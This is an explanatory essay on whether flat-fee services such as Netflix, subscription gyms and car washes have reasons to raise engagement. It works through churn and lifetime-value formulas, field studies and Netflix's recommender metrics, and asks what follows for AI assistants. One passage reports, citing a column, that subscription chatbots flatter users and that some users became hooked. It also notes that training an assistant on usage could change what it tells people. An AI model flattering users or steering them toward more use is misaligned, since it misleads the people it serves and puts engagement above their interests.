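# Do subscription services optimize for engagement? Evidence from Netflix, Spotify and subscription games, and what it implies for AI assistants

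## The claim that subscriptions remove the pull toward engagement, and how to test it

Online consumer services earn money mainly from advertising or subscriptions. Facebook and YouTube are free to use and sell advertising. Netflix (video), Spotify (music) and online subscription games get most or all of their revenue from a flat fee, a recurring charge that stays the same however much the subscriber uses the service. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude charge many of their users in the same way.

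Many people believe that advertising makes online companies compete for users' time, and that subscription products are free of that pressure. Some policy proposals rest on this belief. *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging* (Bhargava, 2023) suggests taxing free platforms on engagement and using the money to subsidize subscriptions to a fee-charging rival. We can test the belief on Netflix, Spotify and subscription games, whose makers spent years tuning recommendations, in-game rewards and autoplay (which starts the next item unless the user stops it) while earning most or all of their income from fees.

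### How a feed earns from attention

An ad-funded feed places advertisements among its posts or videos, so the longer someone scrolls, the more ads they see. Suppose a feed shows one ad a minute and advertisers pay $10 per thousand showings. An extra minute then earns one cent, and ten extra minutes a day earn $36.50 a year from a single user.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, follows this pattern closely. It earned $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). It showed 14% more ads than a year earlier at an average price 12% higher, and multiplying these increases gives almost exactly the 27% growth in its ad revenue. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, attributed the rise in ads shown to more users, more ads per minute and more time spent. She attributed a double-digit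 rise in time spent on Instagram largely to better recommendations. A quarterly report that Meta filed in April 2026 lists "decreases in user engagement, including time spent on our products" first among the things that can reduce ad revenue.

A flat fee removes this link between usage and revenue. Someone who pays $15 a month brings in $180 a year whether she watches for one hour or five hundred, and each hour costs the company a little to deliver. Within a single month, a subscriber who never logs in is therefore the most profitable.

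### The inference from fees to restraint

Parmy Olson gave a popular defense of subscriptions in a Bloomberg column that TechCentral ran in June 2025. She wrote that chatbots make things up and flatter people, but "the subscription model that underpins them is healthy for our wellbeing". She argued that people pay about $20 a month for the premium versions, so the makers design them to be as useful as possible. She expected this to end because subscription revenue has a limit and advertising is the obvious next source. She blamed advertising for the algorithms that Meta and others built to keep people scrolling, and said the same incentive would lead designers to make chatbots compliment users more, ask personal questions to keep them talking, or cultivate emotional attachments.

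The column's strongest point is its comparison with social media, where Meta's own accounts show a clear link between minutes and revenue. It is weaker on chatbots, because the flattery Olson complains of had already appeared in ones that ran on subscriptions. She also mentions a group of "problematic" ChatGPT users whom OpenAI itself described as hooked, when she was still describing ads in ChatGPT as a future development. Flattery may have causes unrelated to revenue, so neither fact refutes her, but both show that the absence of ads was not enough to prevent the behavior she fears ads will cause.

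*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) formalizes the argument with a model in which a user first decides which services to join and then how much attention to give each. Every service chooses a level of "addictiveness", *d*, and a user who spends attention *a* on it gets a benefit *u*(*a*, *d*). The model assumes that a higher *d* lowers the benefit at any given amount of attention but raises the benefit of the next minute, which makes the service harder to put down.

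If a company earns money from attention, it gains by raising addictiveness, *d*, until the user has no more time to give or would refuse to join. If it charges a price that doesn't depend on attention, it can charge at most what the service is worth to the user, and any addictiveness lowers that worth. Ichihashi and Kim prove that every company then sets *d* to zero. They name Netflix and YouTube Premium as services that fit the fee model.

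This is the strongest form of the inference, and it follows from the model's assumptions. It depends mainly on the assumption that the user pays once, on joining, before any habit has formed. In the story used to motivate the model, a far-sighted self decides whether to join, and short-sighted selves later decide how long to stay on. A real subscription comes up for renewal every month. By the sixth month the subscriber already has the habit, and if renewal is automatic, there may be no decision at all. If a subscriber who watched more in March is less likely to cancel in April, the March viewing earns money through April's fee. The model has no second month, so it cannot show whether this happens.

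Other theoretical work supports the claim less than it seems to. Bhargava finds that companies that make money from attention choose overly addictive designs, and he compares them with a responsible competitor that charges fees and has no addictive design. But he assumes the competitor's addictiveness is zero. His model can therefore show whether such a company would survive against a free rival, but not whether a company that charges fees would choose to avoid addictive design, which is the question in dispute.

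### Terms

Six terms recur in the evidence.

- Engagement is how much people use a product, measured for example in hours, plays, messages or days of use. The time that people spend on Instagram is a measure of engagement.
- Retention is the share of subscribers or users who are still there after a given period. If 900 of the 1,000 people who joined in January are still paying in June, retention over those five months is 90%.
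- Churn is the share of subscribers who leave in a given period, usually a month. If 20 of 1,000 subscribers cancel during March, churn for March is 2%.
- A proxy metric is a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is hard to measure. Meta treats reshares and time spent as signs that its system has matched people with the right content.
- A recommender system is the set of algorithms that choose and order what each user sees. Instagram's decides which of its short videos, called Reels, comes next.
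- An A/B test is an experiment that assigns users at random to versions of a product and compares their behavior. Meta credited one new ranking model for Reels with a 0.15% rise in Instagram sessions, a change so small that it takes a comparison of this kind to tell it from ordinary week-to-week swings.

Engagement optimization means choosing product changes or training a system to raise a measure of use, such as hours watched. A rise in hours doesn't by itself show that a service is doing this, because hours also go up when it buys a better series, even if nobody was trying to increase them.

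Engagement and retention usually move together, but not always. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) describes an imagined app that switches to extremely addictive content, which makes each session longer but repels people, so they start fewer sessions. A company that depends on renewals has good reason to avoid this. So does a company that sells ads, since a user who leaves sees none, and Meta warns investors in its quarterly report about losing users as well as about users spending less time on its products. But an advertising company can sell more ads in the longer sessions, which can offset some of the revenue it loses when users leave.

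### Three claims that go under one name

People who say that subscriptions remove the pull toward engagement may be making any of three claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

The no-incentive claim is that a subscription company has no reason to get subscribers to use its product more. It is the boldest of the claims and the easiest to refute. One well-documented company that earns more when its subscribers use the product more, and acts on this, is enough to disprove it as a general rule.

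The weaker-incentive claim is that a subscription company has some reason to increase use, but less than an advertising company. Because the claim is about a difference, testing it requires a comparison, ideally between versions of the same service with and without ads. Facebook in the European Union is one example, since Meta began offering an ad-free subscription there in November 2023. The claim would still hold if a fee removed nine tenths of the incentive in one business and hardly any in another.

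The better-use claim is that whatever use a subscription company encourages is better for the user. This could be true even if the company relentlessly tries to increase hours of use, as long as those hours are good for the user, and it could be false even if the company never considers hours. Economic theory is divided on the claim.

Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, conclude that users are worse off when a platform is funded by ads than when it is funded by subscriptions. In their model, some users think ads are more informative than they are and buy too much of the advertised product, which raises its price for everyone. But the model holds each user's total time on the platform fixed. The harm comes entirely from misleading ads, so the result would be a reason to prefer subscriptions even if Netflix tried as hard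 as Instagram to increase the hours people spend on it. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) finds a different advantage in lower ad revenue. As ad revenue rises in that model, the platform spends less on the quality of its content and distributes it to more people.

Ichihashi and Kim's theorem favors subscriptions on addictiveness, but they also prove that when at least two services compete for a fixed amount of users' time, users are better off with free, addictive services than with paid, harmless ones. For example, take one of the benefit functions they suggest, *u* = 1 − e^−(*a* − *d*), and a user with two units of time to split between two services. The paid services yield a total benefit of about 1.26 but charge 0.80 between them, which leaves her with 0.47 after rounding. The free services yield only 0.77, but she keeps all of it. Addictiveness reduces her benefit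 by less than the fees would have. The example depends on its assumptions as much as the theorem does, above all the assumption that the user foresees what the addictive service will do to her before she joins. Still, it shows that a less addictive service can leave the user worse off once its price is counted.

### Six questions, in order

Judging a particular service means answering six questions. The order matters because each answer affects how much the next one can prove.

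1. Does more use pay? A subscription company gains from an extra hour if the hour makes the subscriber likelier to renew, or willing to accept a higher price, by more than it costs to serve. If heavy users cancel as often as light ones, the no-incentive claim looks sound. If they cancel less, that is evidence against it, though weaker than it looks: people who love a service both use it more and keep it, and the company gains by pushing up hours only if the hours themselves cause people to stay.

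2. What does the company measure? A motive is not yet conduct. A company that judges its product changes by hours, plays or sessions is optimizing engagement, and this holds even when its managers care only about retention and use hours as a proxy metric for it. Evidence that a company rejects changes which raise hours but leave retention or satisfaction flat would favor the claim.

3. What do the features do? Companies can aim at hours and miss. The best evidence comes from experiments that switch a feature off for some users at random. If people watch just as much without autoplay, the company's intentions have had little effect on anyone through that feature. If they watch less, the feature was adding use that people did not go on to choose once they had to ask for it.

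4. Is advertising the real cause? Netflix and Spotify both sell or give away plans with ads alongside their ad-free ones, so a defender of the claim can say that the ads explain whatever the first three questions turn up. Dates help here, and so do comparisons between plans. Engagement optimization that began before a company sold ads, or that is just as strong for subscribers who see none, counts against the no-incentive claim. A marked increase after ads arrive would support the weaker-incentive claim.

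5. Is the extra use worth having? Only this question bears directly on the better-use claim. Ichihashi and Kim themselves consider features that make a service both more valuable and more absorbing, and in that case competition between companies improves quality. An extra hour that people are glad of afterwards is no charge against the company that encouraged it. Regret, lost sleep, or a willingness to pay for a limit on one's own use would be.

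6. Does the case carry over to AI? Evidence about films and songs transfers to AI assistants only as far as the incentives and the methods are alike. The incentives may well differ, since an assistant has to compute every answer afresh and a heavy user on a flat fee can cost more than she pays. That would help the claim, perhaps more than anything in the history of streaming does. The methods differ too. A recommender system picks from things other people have made, whereas an assistant writes its own side of the conversation, so training that rewards longer or more frequent use could change what it tells people. What companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI state about engagement is therefore weaker evidence than what they measure and train on.

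## Work out whether more use pays under a flat fee

Under a flat fee, more use raises profit only if it brings in more revenue, through longer subscriptions or a higher price, than it costs to serve. A formula for the value of a subscriber makes this condition exact.

### The value of a subscriber

Let *p* be the monthly price, *c* the cost of serving one more hour (the marginal cost), *h* the hours a subscriber uses in a month, and *x*(*h*) the monthly churn among people who use the service that much. Each month the company keeps *p* − *ch*. A new subscriber certainly pays for the first month, pays for the second with probability 1 − *x*, for the third with probability (1 − *x*)², and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/*x*, so with churn of 2% the average subscriber stays for 50 months. Her lifetime value, meaning the profit the company expects from her before she leaves, is

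*V* = (*p* − *ch*) / *x*(*h*)

If she uses the service for one more hour every month, the top of the fraction falls by *c*. The bottom falls too if the extra hour makes her less likely to leave. Write *x*′ for the change in churn per extra hour, which is negative when use keeps people subscribed. Differentiating gives

d*V*/d*h* = [−*cx* − (*p* − *ch*)*x*′] / *x*²

and this is positive when

−*x*′/*x* > *c* / (*p* − *ch*)

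One more hour of use a month pays when the proportional fall in churn it brings is larger than its cost as a share of what the company keeps each month.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. The price is $15, the subscriber uses the service for 40 hours a month, and a 41st hour cuts monthly churn from 2% to 1.98%.

| | Serving an hour costs $0.01 | Serving an hour costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
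| Monthly profit at 40 hours | $14.60 | $7.00 |
| Lifetime value at 40 hours | $730 | $350 |
| Monthly profit at 41 hours | $14.59 | $6.80 |
| Lifetime value at 41 hours | about $737 | about $343 |
| Fall in churn needed to break even | 0.07% | 2.9% |

In both columns, churn falls by 1% of its level. The company with low hourly costs gains $7 from the extra use, while the company with high hourly costs loses $7. The break-even cost is about 10.7 cents an hour. Netflix behaves like a company with costs below that level, since its recommender optimizes for plays and thumbs ratings as proxies for long-term retention, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026).

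The formula values a dollar received in four years the same as a dollar today. If the company discounts future income at a monthly rate *r*, the left side of the condition becomes −*x*′/(*x* + *r*). At 1% a month, the fall in churn in the example then counts for 0.67% instead of 1%. This weakens the incentive but doesn't reverse it in either column. An extra hour of use a month also pays, even if churn doesn't change, when it lets the company raise its fee by more than *c*.

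Churn can't fall forever, so the benefit of extra hours must eventually run out. Suppose churn *x* is 10% for someone who never opens the service and approaches 2% as her monthly hours *h* rise, following *x* = 0.02 + 0.08e^(−*h*/10). An extra hour then cuts churn by 7% of its current level for a subscriber at five hours a month, but by only 0.1% for one at sixty. With these numbers, the company's profit peaks at about 63 hours a month if each hour costs it one cent and at about 27 if each costs twenty. A subscription company may thus have a strong reason to turn a light user into a regular one but hardly any reason to get a heavy user to spend more hours.

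Advertising income has no such ceiling. A free service with the same churn and the same cost of one cent an hour, showing one ad a minute at $10 per thousand showings, would earn 59 cents an hour after costs. The 41st hour would raise lifetime value from $1,180 to about $1,222, a gain six times as large as the subscription company's. This fits the claim that subscriptions create a weaker incentive to increase use, but the result depends on the number of ads. At ten ads an hour, the free service would gain only about $6, slightly less than the subscription company.

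### Subscribers who pay and rarely come

The formula assumes that how much subscribers use a service affects whether they decide to leave. But some subscribers go months without making any decision, and for them more use can reduce the service's profit.

The best-known evidence comes from gyms. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years, matching billing records with the card swipes that logged each visit. Two of the clubs offered a monthly contract at $70 to $85, which renewed until the member cancelled, and a ten-visit pass for $100. Members who paid more than $70 a month came 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when the pass would have cost them $10. Eighty percent of monthly members would have paid less by the visit, and the average member without an employer's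 subsidy paid roughly $1,400, about $600 more than they needed to.

Users expected to visit the gym 9.5 times a month, but actual attendance was 4.17 visits. An average of 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and cancellation, which comes to $196 at the standard $85 monthly fee. Members on monthly contracts were also 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a year in advance, even though the monthly members paid extra for the freedom to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that people are overconfident about both how often they will exercise and how promptly they will cancel if they don't.

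Watching a film takes far less effort than going to the gym, so the size of these errors may not carry over to streaming. The delay in cancelling is more likely to apply, because most digital subscriptions also renew by default. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) measured this delay using records from a large American payment card network, looking at what happened when a bank replaced an expired or missing card. A subscription that had been renewing automatically then usually ends unless the subscriber enters the new card details.

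Their final sample held about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large services, whose names they had to keep secret, in categories that included entertainment, newspapers and home security. In the two months around a card replacement, the share of the original subscribers still paying fell by an average of eight percentage points a month, compared with two in other months. People moving their subscriptions to another card is unlikely to explain much of the drop, because spending on groceries and gas on the new cards returned fully to its old level.

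Einav and colleagues then fitted a model in which subscribers only sometimes consider whether the service is still worth its price. On average they do so in 18% of months, ranging from 4.5% to 50% across services. In the model, this inattention raises revenue by an average of 87% over what it would be if subscribers reconsidered every month, with a range of 14% to 230% across services. At the service with the largest effect, the average subscription lasts 14.2 months, compared with 3.9 months under full attention. An alternative model, in which people notice the charge but find cancelling a nuisance, gives an average revenue increase of 120%. Einav and colleagues can't separate these explanations with the card data, but they think inattention is probably more important.

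Einav and colleagues' figures don't account for any effect of forgetfulness on who signs up. People who expect to forget to cancel may stay away, and a European newspaper experiment they cite found that automatic renewal reduced sign-ups. The card records also show payments but not use, so they can't be used to work out how many of the forgetful subscribers had stopped using the service altogether. They do show that a large share of subscription income can come from people who would leave if they had to choose whether to stay.

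### When a reminder loses money

Suppose a subscriber no longer wants a $15-a-month service and will cancel as soon as she thinks about it. If she thinks about it in 18% of months, she will pay for about five and a half months on average, including the current one. She costs nothing to serve, so she is worth $83 to the company. A message inviting her to come back makes her think about it today, and she then either cancels or returns as an ordinary subscriber, worth $730 (from the one-cent column of the table). The company gains from the message only if her chance of returning is above 83/730, or about 11%.

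If an hour of use costs the company twenty cents, an ordinary subscriber is worth only $350, and the message needs a better than 24% chance of success to be worth sending. At the least attentive of the ten services, where people reconsider in 4.5% of months, the same forgetful subscriber would be worth $333. The message would then need a 46% chance of success if hours are cheap and a 95% chance if they cost twenty cents. In the twenty-cent case, the company does best not to message her.

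Reminders can cost a company money even when nobody cancels, because subscribers who would have stayed anyway may use the service more. Wang, Lu and Shi (2022), in *Does Customer Email Engagement Improve Profitability?*, tested this at an American car wash chain that sells unlimited washes for a monthly fee. All 4,077 new subscribers in the experiment received two emails in the first month. In the second month, 2,451 of them, chosen at random, received two more, and the rest received none.

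The additional emails made customers 7.4% more likely to still be subscribed five months into the experiment and increased washes per period by 7.0%, so they improved both retention and engagement. Wang and colleagues then calculated lifetime value, including the cost of each wash. Profit rose for subscribers on the most expensive plan, at $30 to $40 a month, and for those on the middle plan who came rarely. It fell for everyone on the cheapest plan, at $10 to $20, and for middle-plan subscribers who already came often. They estimated that emailing only the profitable groups would raise the company's profit by 17.8%. This is close to a field test of the condition above, because whether the same emails were profitable depended on the margin left after each wash. However, the subscribers had all joined recently, so few are likely to have had time to forget what they were paying for.

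Contact can also drive away people who had been paying without much thought. *The perils of proactive churn prevention using plan recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) analyzes an experiment on 65,000 South American cell phone users, in which a phone company encouraged some of them to switch to a plan that would cost them less. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers it contacted left, compared with 6% of those it didn't. Columbia Business School's *Some customers are best left alone* notes that such contact may alert people to how much they are spending. Ascarza and her co-authors found support for that explanation and for another, that the offer broke customers' habit of staying put. The messages recommended a plan and didn't ask anyone to make more calls, so the result is evidence about the risk of prompting customers to reconsider and doesn't show what extra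 use would have done.

Subscribers who pay without using the service are an exception to the idea that more use pays, but a limited one. The gym members who stopped going cancelled a little over two months later, on average. When an extra hour of use costs a company little, it earns far more from a subscriber who stays because they keep using the service than from one who has stopped using it and not yet cancelled.

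### Formal models of advertising and subscription funding

Economists have built several models comparing the two ways of earning money, but most leave out renewal, which is how use brings in revenue under a flat fee.

Ichihashi and Kim prove that companies charging fees choose zero addictiveness, but they assume that the user pays only once, when she joins. If she also has to pay to renew, the result can reverse. In their model, a user who has joined gets a benefit *u*(*a*, *d*) from spending time *a* on a service with addictiveness *d*. If she spends no time on it, she gets *u*(0, *d*), which can be negative. If the habit outlasts the subscription, she still gets *u*(0, *d*) after cancelling, rather than zero. The most she would pay to renew is then *u*(*a*, *d*) − *u*(0, *d*), which rises with *d* because addictiveness makes each minute on the service worth more to her once she has joined.

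With the benefit function used earlier, *u* = 1 − e^−(*a* − *d*), and two units of time, raising *d* from 0 to 0.5 lowers what she would pay to join from 0.86 to 0.78 but raises what she would pay to stay from 0.86 to 1.43. Ichihashi and Kim don't analyze this case, and a user who foresaw the later charges would be warier of joining. But their conclusion about fees depends on when the user pays as well as on what the company sells.

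In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the harm comes from misleading ads. Users who read ads correctly buy the same amount on average with or without them, so the platform earns all its ad revenue from users whom the ads mislead. Competition between platforms doesn't remove the harm, though a tax on ad revenue can help. Acemoglu and colleagues report similar results when users choose how long to stay instead of spending a fixed time, but the platform still can't make its service harder to stop using.

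Other models rank platforms by quality. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, in which ad revenue lowers quality, places platforms that mix fees and ads between ad-free platforms and free ones. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI platforms, where better service takes more computing power. In that model, adding plans with ads can bring useful service to people who would get none under pure subscription, while users of the partly ad-funded and ad-free plans end up worse off. Both models compare the quality of what the company offers, but they don't establish whether it would want a given subscriber to use the service for longer.

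*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) addresses the question more directly in an extension where a subscriber may leave after any period. Her chance of staying depends on her experience so far, which the model updates after each query. The company therefore has a reason to look after people who have already paid. But another query helps keep her only if it improves her experience.

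Kellogg Insight's *Free or Paid Subscription?* (2025) describes a model by Sarit Markovich and Yaron Yehezkel of how companies choose between free and paid service. In the model, free service is most profitable for a company that needs a large network of users and collects valuable data about them, as Facebook does. Subscriptions suit companies where either of these is weak, and the article lists Netflix and Spotify among those whose data is less valuable. If that is right, Facebook and Netflix would differ in their products and users even if both charged the same fee, so we can't assume that ads explain a difference in how hard they push for use.

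### Two mistakes in reading use and retention

Whether more use pays depends on *x*′, the change in churn that an extra hour of use causes. Companies can easily observe how churn differs between heavy and light users, but some of that difference exists only because people who love a service both use it more and keep it. A decision to leave can also cause the drop in use, as when someone who has already decided to cancel stops watching first.

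*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Netflix employees, describes how the company studied whether trying a new, unnamed type of entertainment made members more likely to be subscribed two months later. Netflix can't force a random half of its members to try something, so the analysis had to compare members who chose to try it with those who didn't.

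Chou and colleagues first estimated the effect with a standard regression that controlled for members' earlier viewing. They then calculated how likely each member was to try the new type and, to make the comparison fairer, excluded members who were nearly certain to try it or nearly certain not to. The estimated effect fell to 25% of the first figure. They attribute the gap to early adopters, who may be heavier Netflix users in general or devoted fans of the underlying titles. Some of the gap may reflect the narrower group of members in the second estimate, and the adjustment can't remove differences that Netflix doesn't record.

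An error of that size can change the decision. If the extra hour causes only a quarter of the 1% fall in churn in the earlier example, the break-even cost drops from 10.7 cents an hour to 3.4 cents. A company that spends five cents an hour would then lose money on every hour it added, even though its figures showed a gain.

Experiments help, but they randomly assign a feature rather than viewing time. Suppose better recommendations raise both viewing and retention in an A/B test. People may have stayed because they liked what they found, and watched more for the same reason. A different feature that added the same number of hours without pleasing anyone might not change churn.

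Some hours of viewing also matter more for renewal than others. An extra hour may make the difference for someone who had nearly stopped watching, but a devoted viewer's sixtieth hour of the month probably has no effect. In another Netflix case, Chou and colleagues estimated how retention changed with increasing amounts of an unnamed treatment in four groups of members. One group benefited a great deal. Another showed almost no further gain at higher amounts, although the average across all members was positive.

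Different activities can also have overlapping effects. Chou and colleagues compared two related treatments that each seemed to raise retention by roughly the same amount. When they put both into one model, the first effect remained, but the second shrank until they could no longer reliably distinguish it from zero. A company that counted every hour of the second activity at full value would credit it with subscribers whom the first had kept.

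## Find the metric: how Netflix tests its recommendations

Netflix has to choose which version of its product to release, even though it can't be sure which hours of viewing keep people subscribed. It has published unusually detailed accounts of how it chooses, beginning with *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015). Both authors worked at Netflix, which then had more than 65 million members and earned all its streaming revenue from their monthly fees, so advertising can't explain the interest in viewing time that the paper describes.

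### From fees to hours

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt start from revenue, which rises and falls with the number of members. That number depends on how many people join, how many cancel and how many former members return. A better recommendation algorithm directly affects only current members, so its main purpose is to keep them from cancelling.

Cancellations were already rare, however. Monthly churn was in the low single digits, and much of it came from failed payments rather than decisions to leave. Only a very good change to the recommendations raised retention by even 0.1 percentage points. But Gomez-Uribe and Hunt had noticed that retention tended to improve when members watched more. Netflix therefore compared algorithms on both hours watched and cancellations, with the goal of "maximizing medium-term engagement with Netflix and member retention rates".

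They also defend subscriptions, reasoning that because members can cancel easily, a product change can raise revenue only by giving members more value. This is convincing for members who reconsider the service every month, but less so for the many subscribers who, according to Einav and colleagues' card data, rarely do.

When Netflix mainly rented out DVDs by mail, it tried to predict how many stars a member would give a film, partly because a rating was the main sign that anyone had watched it. Streaming gave it records of what people played, how they watched it and which recommendations they ignored. What people watched did not always match their opinions. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. People often prefer the list that includes the original version of the series, but the other list, which leans more toward popular titles,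 did better in an A/B test.

### What wins a test

Netflix couldn't rely on retention alone because detecting small changes in it takes millions of members. Suppose a test has two groups of *n* members, and a share *p* of each group stays subscribed. By chance alone, the difference between the groups varies with a standard deviation of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Netflix treats a difference as real when it is at least 1.96 times this standard deviation. At 50% retention, a difference of 0.1 percentage points counts as real only if each group has about 2 million members. A test of that size would detect a true effect of 0.1 points only half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 4 million members per group.

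Detecting the drop in the earlier example, where an extra hour of use cut monthly churn from 2% to 1.98%, would also require almost 4 million members per group in a one-month test, and Netflix typically compared five to ten versions at once. A change in hours is easier to detect because almost any member can watch a little more or less, while only a few are so close to cancelling that a better recommendation could keep them.

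The tests ran for two to six months. Netflix checked whether members used the altered feature more, whether they watched more in total and whether more of them kept their subscriptions. Several changes a year improved all three. A larger number increased total hours with no detectable effect on retention. An even larger number increased only the use of the altered feature, sometimes by drawing viewing away from other parts of Netflix. When total hours rose without a detectable change in retention, Netflix couldn't tell from the test whether there was no effect on retention or one too small to detect.

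Gomez-Uribe and Hunt count a change that raises total viewing hours but not retention as a win, though a less clear one. They describe no case in which Netflix rejected such a change. Netflix was thus optimizing for engagement before it sold ads, which is strong evidence against the claim that subscription services have no incentive to do so.

Viewing hours also affected how Netflix interpreted retention. If retention rose in a test but viewing didn't, the company usually assumed the result was luck and ran the test again, and the gain usually disappeared. Retesting is sensible when retention is so hard to measure, but it means that a feature that kept members happy with less viewing, for example by helping them find one good film, would have had to pass a second test.

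The link between hours and retention may look stronger than it is. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, explains why. Suppose a company splits its users at random into two groups and treats both identically. One group will happen to contain a few more keen users, who both watch more and cancel less. Over many such splits, the group that watches more will also tend to have higher retention, even though the company has changed nothing. Real tests with small effects contain the same kind of noise. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt don't explain how they established the correlation they relied on, though Netflix researchers have since published ways to correct for this noise.

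Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledge a different flaw in counting hours. A member who discovers a film watches for perhaps two hours, but one who discovers a long series may watch 60 hour-long episodes. Counting hours gives long series "far too much credit", while counting the number of different titles may favor films too much. They listed this as an open problem. An algorithm judged only by hours could recommend a long series over a film that the member would have enjoyed more.

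Two figures from Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's article have become well known. The first is that recommendations influenced the choice of about 80% of hours streamed, with search accounting for the rest. This includes viewing that members would have found some other way, so it doesn't measure how much viewing the recommendations caused. The second is their estimate that personalization and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year. They based it on a fall in monthly churn of several percentage points over years of development, which left fewer departing members to replace, but they don't show the calculation or explain how they separated the effect of recommendations from that of better shows.

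### Rewards for long-term satisfaction

By 2024 Netflix was training its recommender on a more elaborate target than plays or hours. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. Each time a member visits, the system recommends titles and records what she does, such as skipping a title, playing it, finishing it or rating it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A formula called a proxy reward turns these actions into a score, and training adjusts the system to earn higher scores.

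The simplest proxy reward gives one point whenever a member plays a recommended title. Pan and colleagues warn that optimizing for it too hard can promote clickbait, which attracts plays but may reduce satisfaction later. In their example, a better reward for the series *One Piece* combines whether the member played it, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. The table uses invented numbers to show how counting completions can change which title scores highest, and omits thumbs for simplicity.

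| | Clickbait title | Well-liked title |
|---|---|---|
| Play it when Netflix recommends it | 30% | 20% |
| Play it and finish it | 3% | 12% |
| Average reward with 1 point for a play | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average reward with 2 more points for finishing | 0.36 | 0.44 |

A member might watch a few minutes of *One Piece* on the first day and finish the series several weeks later. A reward calculated the next morning would treat that successful recommendation as a failure, but if Netflix waited for weeks, its system would fall behind, especially on new titles. Netflix therefore uses another model to predict whether the member will finish the series, based on what she has done so far, and uses that prediction in the reward until the outcome is known.

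The reward can still be wrong, so Netflix checks it with A/B tests. Sometimes a new model earns higher rewards on past data but has no effect, or a harmful one, when members use it. Pan and colleagues usually take this to mean that the reward doesn't match long-term satisfaction. Suppose short films are the easiest titles to finish, so a more accurate model recommends more of them. Its rewards would rise, but members might be no happier. Engineers could then give more credit for finishing a long season, retrain the model and run another test.

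This process gives Netflix a reason to avoid recommending titles that people start and abandon, which somewhat supports the better-use claim. But Netflix infers satisfaction mostly from viewing, and Pan and colleagues call retention their "north star", the outcome the company ultimately wants. If a member stays up to finish a season and regrets it, the system receives the same reward as if she were glad she had, unless she gives the season a thumbs-down.

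Netflix also uses proxies to decide which changes to release after a test. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company compared a new proxy metric with the one it had been using, based on 123 past tests that all aimed to raise engagement. Netflix checked which metric would have led it to release the changes that improved its north star metric the most. The new metric did better, and Netflix had since calculated it for 257 tests.

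Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, addresses what to do when a proxy and retention disagree. Chou, a Netflix researcher, combines them into a single score:

*Z* = *aP* + (1 − *a*)*Y*

Here *P* and *Y* are the measured effects on the proxy and the north star, and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. Chou chooses the weight that produces the largest gain in the north star over many tests. A good proxy gets more weight, but it gets less in larger tests because they measure retention more precisely. With the invented values in Chou's simulation, the proxy gets about 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 users and about 11% when each has 20,000. Even at 11%, the proxy has about half the influence on the score, because its typical simulated effects are ten times as large as those on the north star.

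Chou notes that the vast majority of changes to a digital product affect retention so little that only a very large test could detect the effect. After an ordinary test, a company can therefore adopt a change that raises engagement even if measured retention dips slightly, because the dip is probably noise. This means a company that cares only about retention can still base most of its everyday decisions on engagement.

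### The 2025 holdback experiment

Individual tests don't show the combined effect of these changes. To measure it, Netflix occasionally runs a holdback experiment, which keeps one group on an old version of the product while others receive each new release. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports on one that ran for 60 days between February and April 2025 and included 8,559,252 subscribers.

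One group kept the recommender as it was at the start of the experiment, while the other got every personalization improvement Netflix released during it. These included new model designs, new input data, specialized models for particular parts of the app, and changes to the weight given to plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings in training. Netflix had tested each change separately before adding it.

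| Measure | Effect of two months of improvements |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Titles watched to the 15-, 30- or 45-minute mark | +1.3% at each mark |
| Positive thumbs ratings | +0.57% |

For someone who watches an hour and a half a day, an extra 0.37% is about 20 seconds. Netflix members watched nearly 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, and 0.37% of that is about 360 million hours. The effects held steady or grew from week to week, so they were probably not just a reaction to seeing something new.

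Besides increasing viewing, the improved system recommended the most-played 5% of titles less often and moderately popular ones more often. Members also became 0.47% more likely to play something on a given visit. According to the paper, older algorithms tend to fall back on hits when they have too little data on who would like a less popular title. A better algorithm needs less data to identify that audience, so some members who would have rejected a hit now see something they want to watch.

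The results on quality were more mixed. In the paper, a title counts as completed if a member watches it for a set number of minutes on the first day, or to the end if the title is shorter than that. Members completed more titles whether the threshold was 15, 30 or 45 minutes. But the average member watched a slightly smaller share of titles for 30 minutes, and gave a positive rating to a slightly smaller share. The shares that reached 15 and 45 minutes didn't change measurably, nor did the ratio of positive to negative ratings.

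The paper suggests that the extra plays were of titles that members would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a member plays ten titles and likes eight. Better recommendations lead her to try an eleventh, which she has a 50% chance of liking. On average she now likes 8.5 titles out of 11, so the share she likes falls from 80% to 77%, even though none of her original choices got worse.

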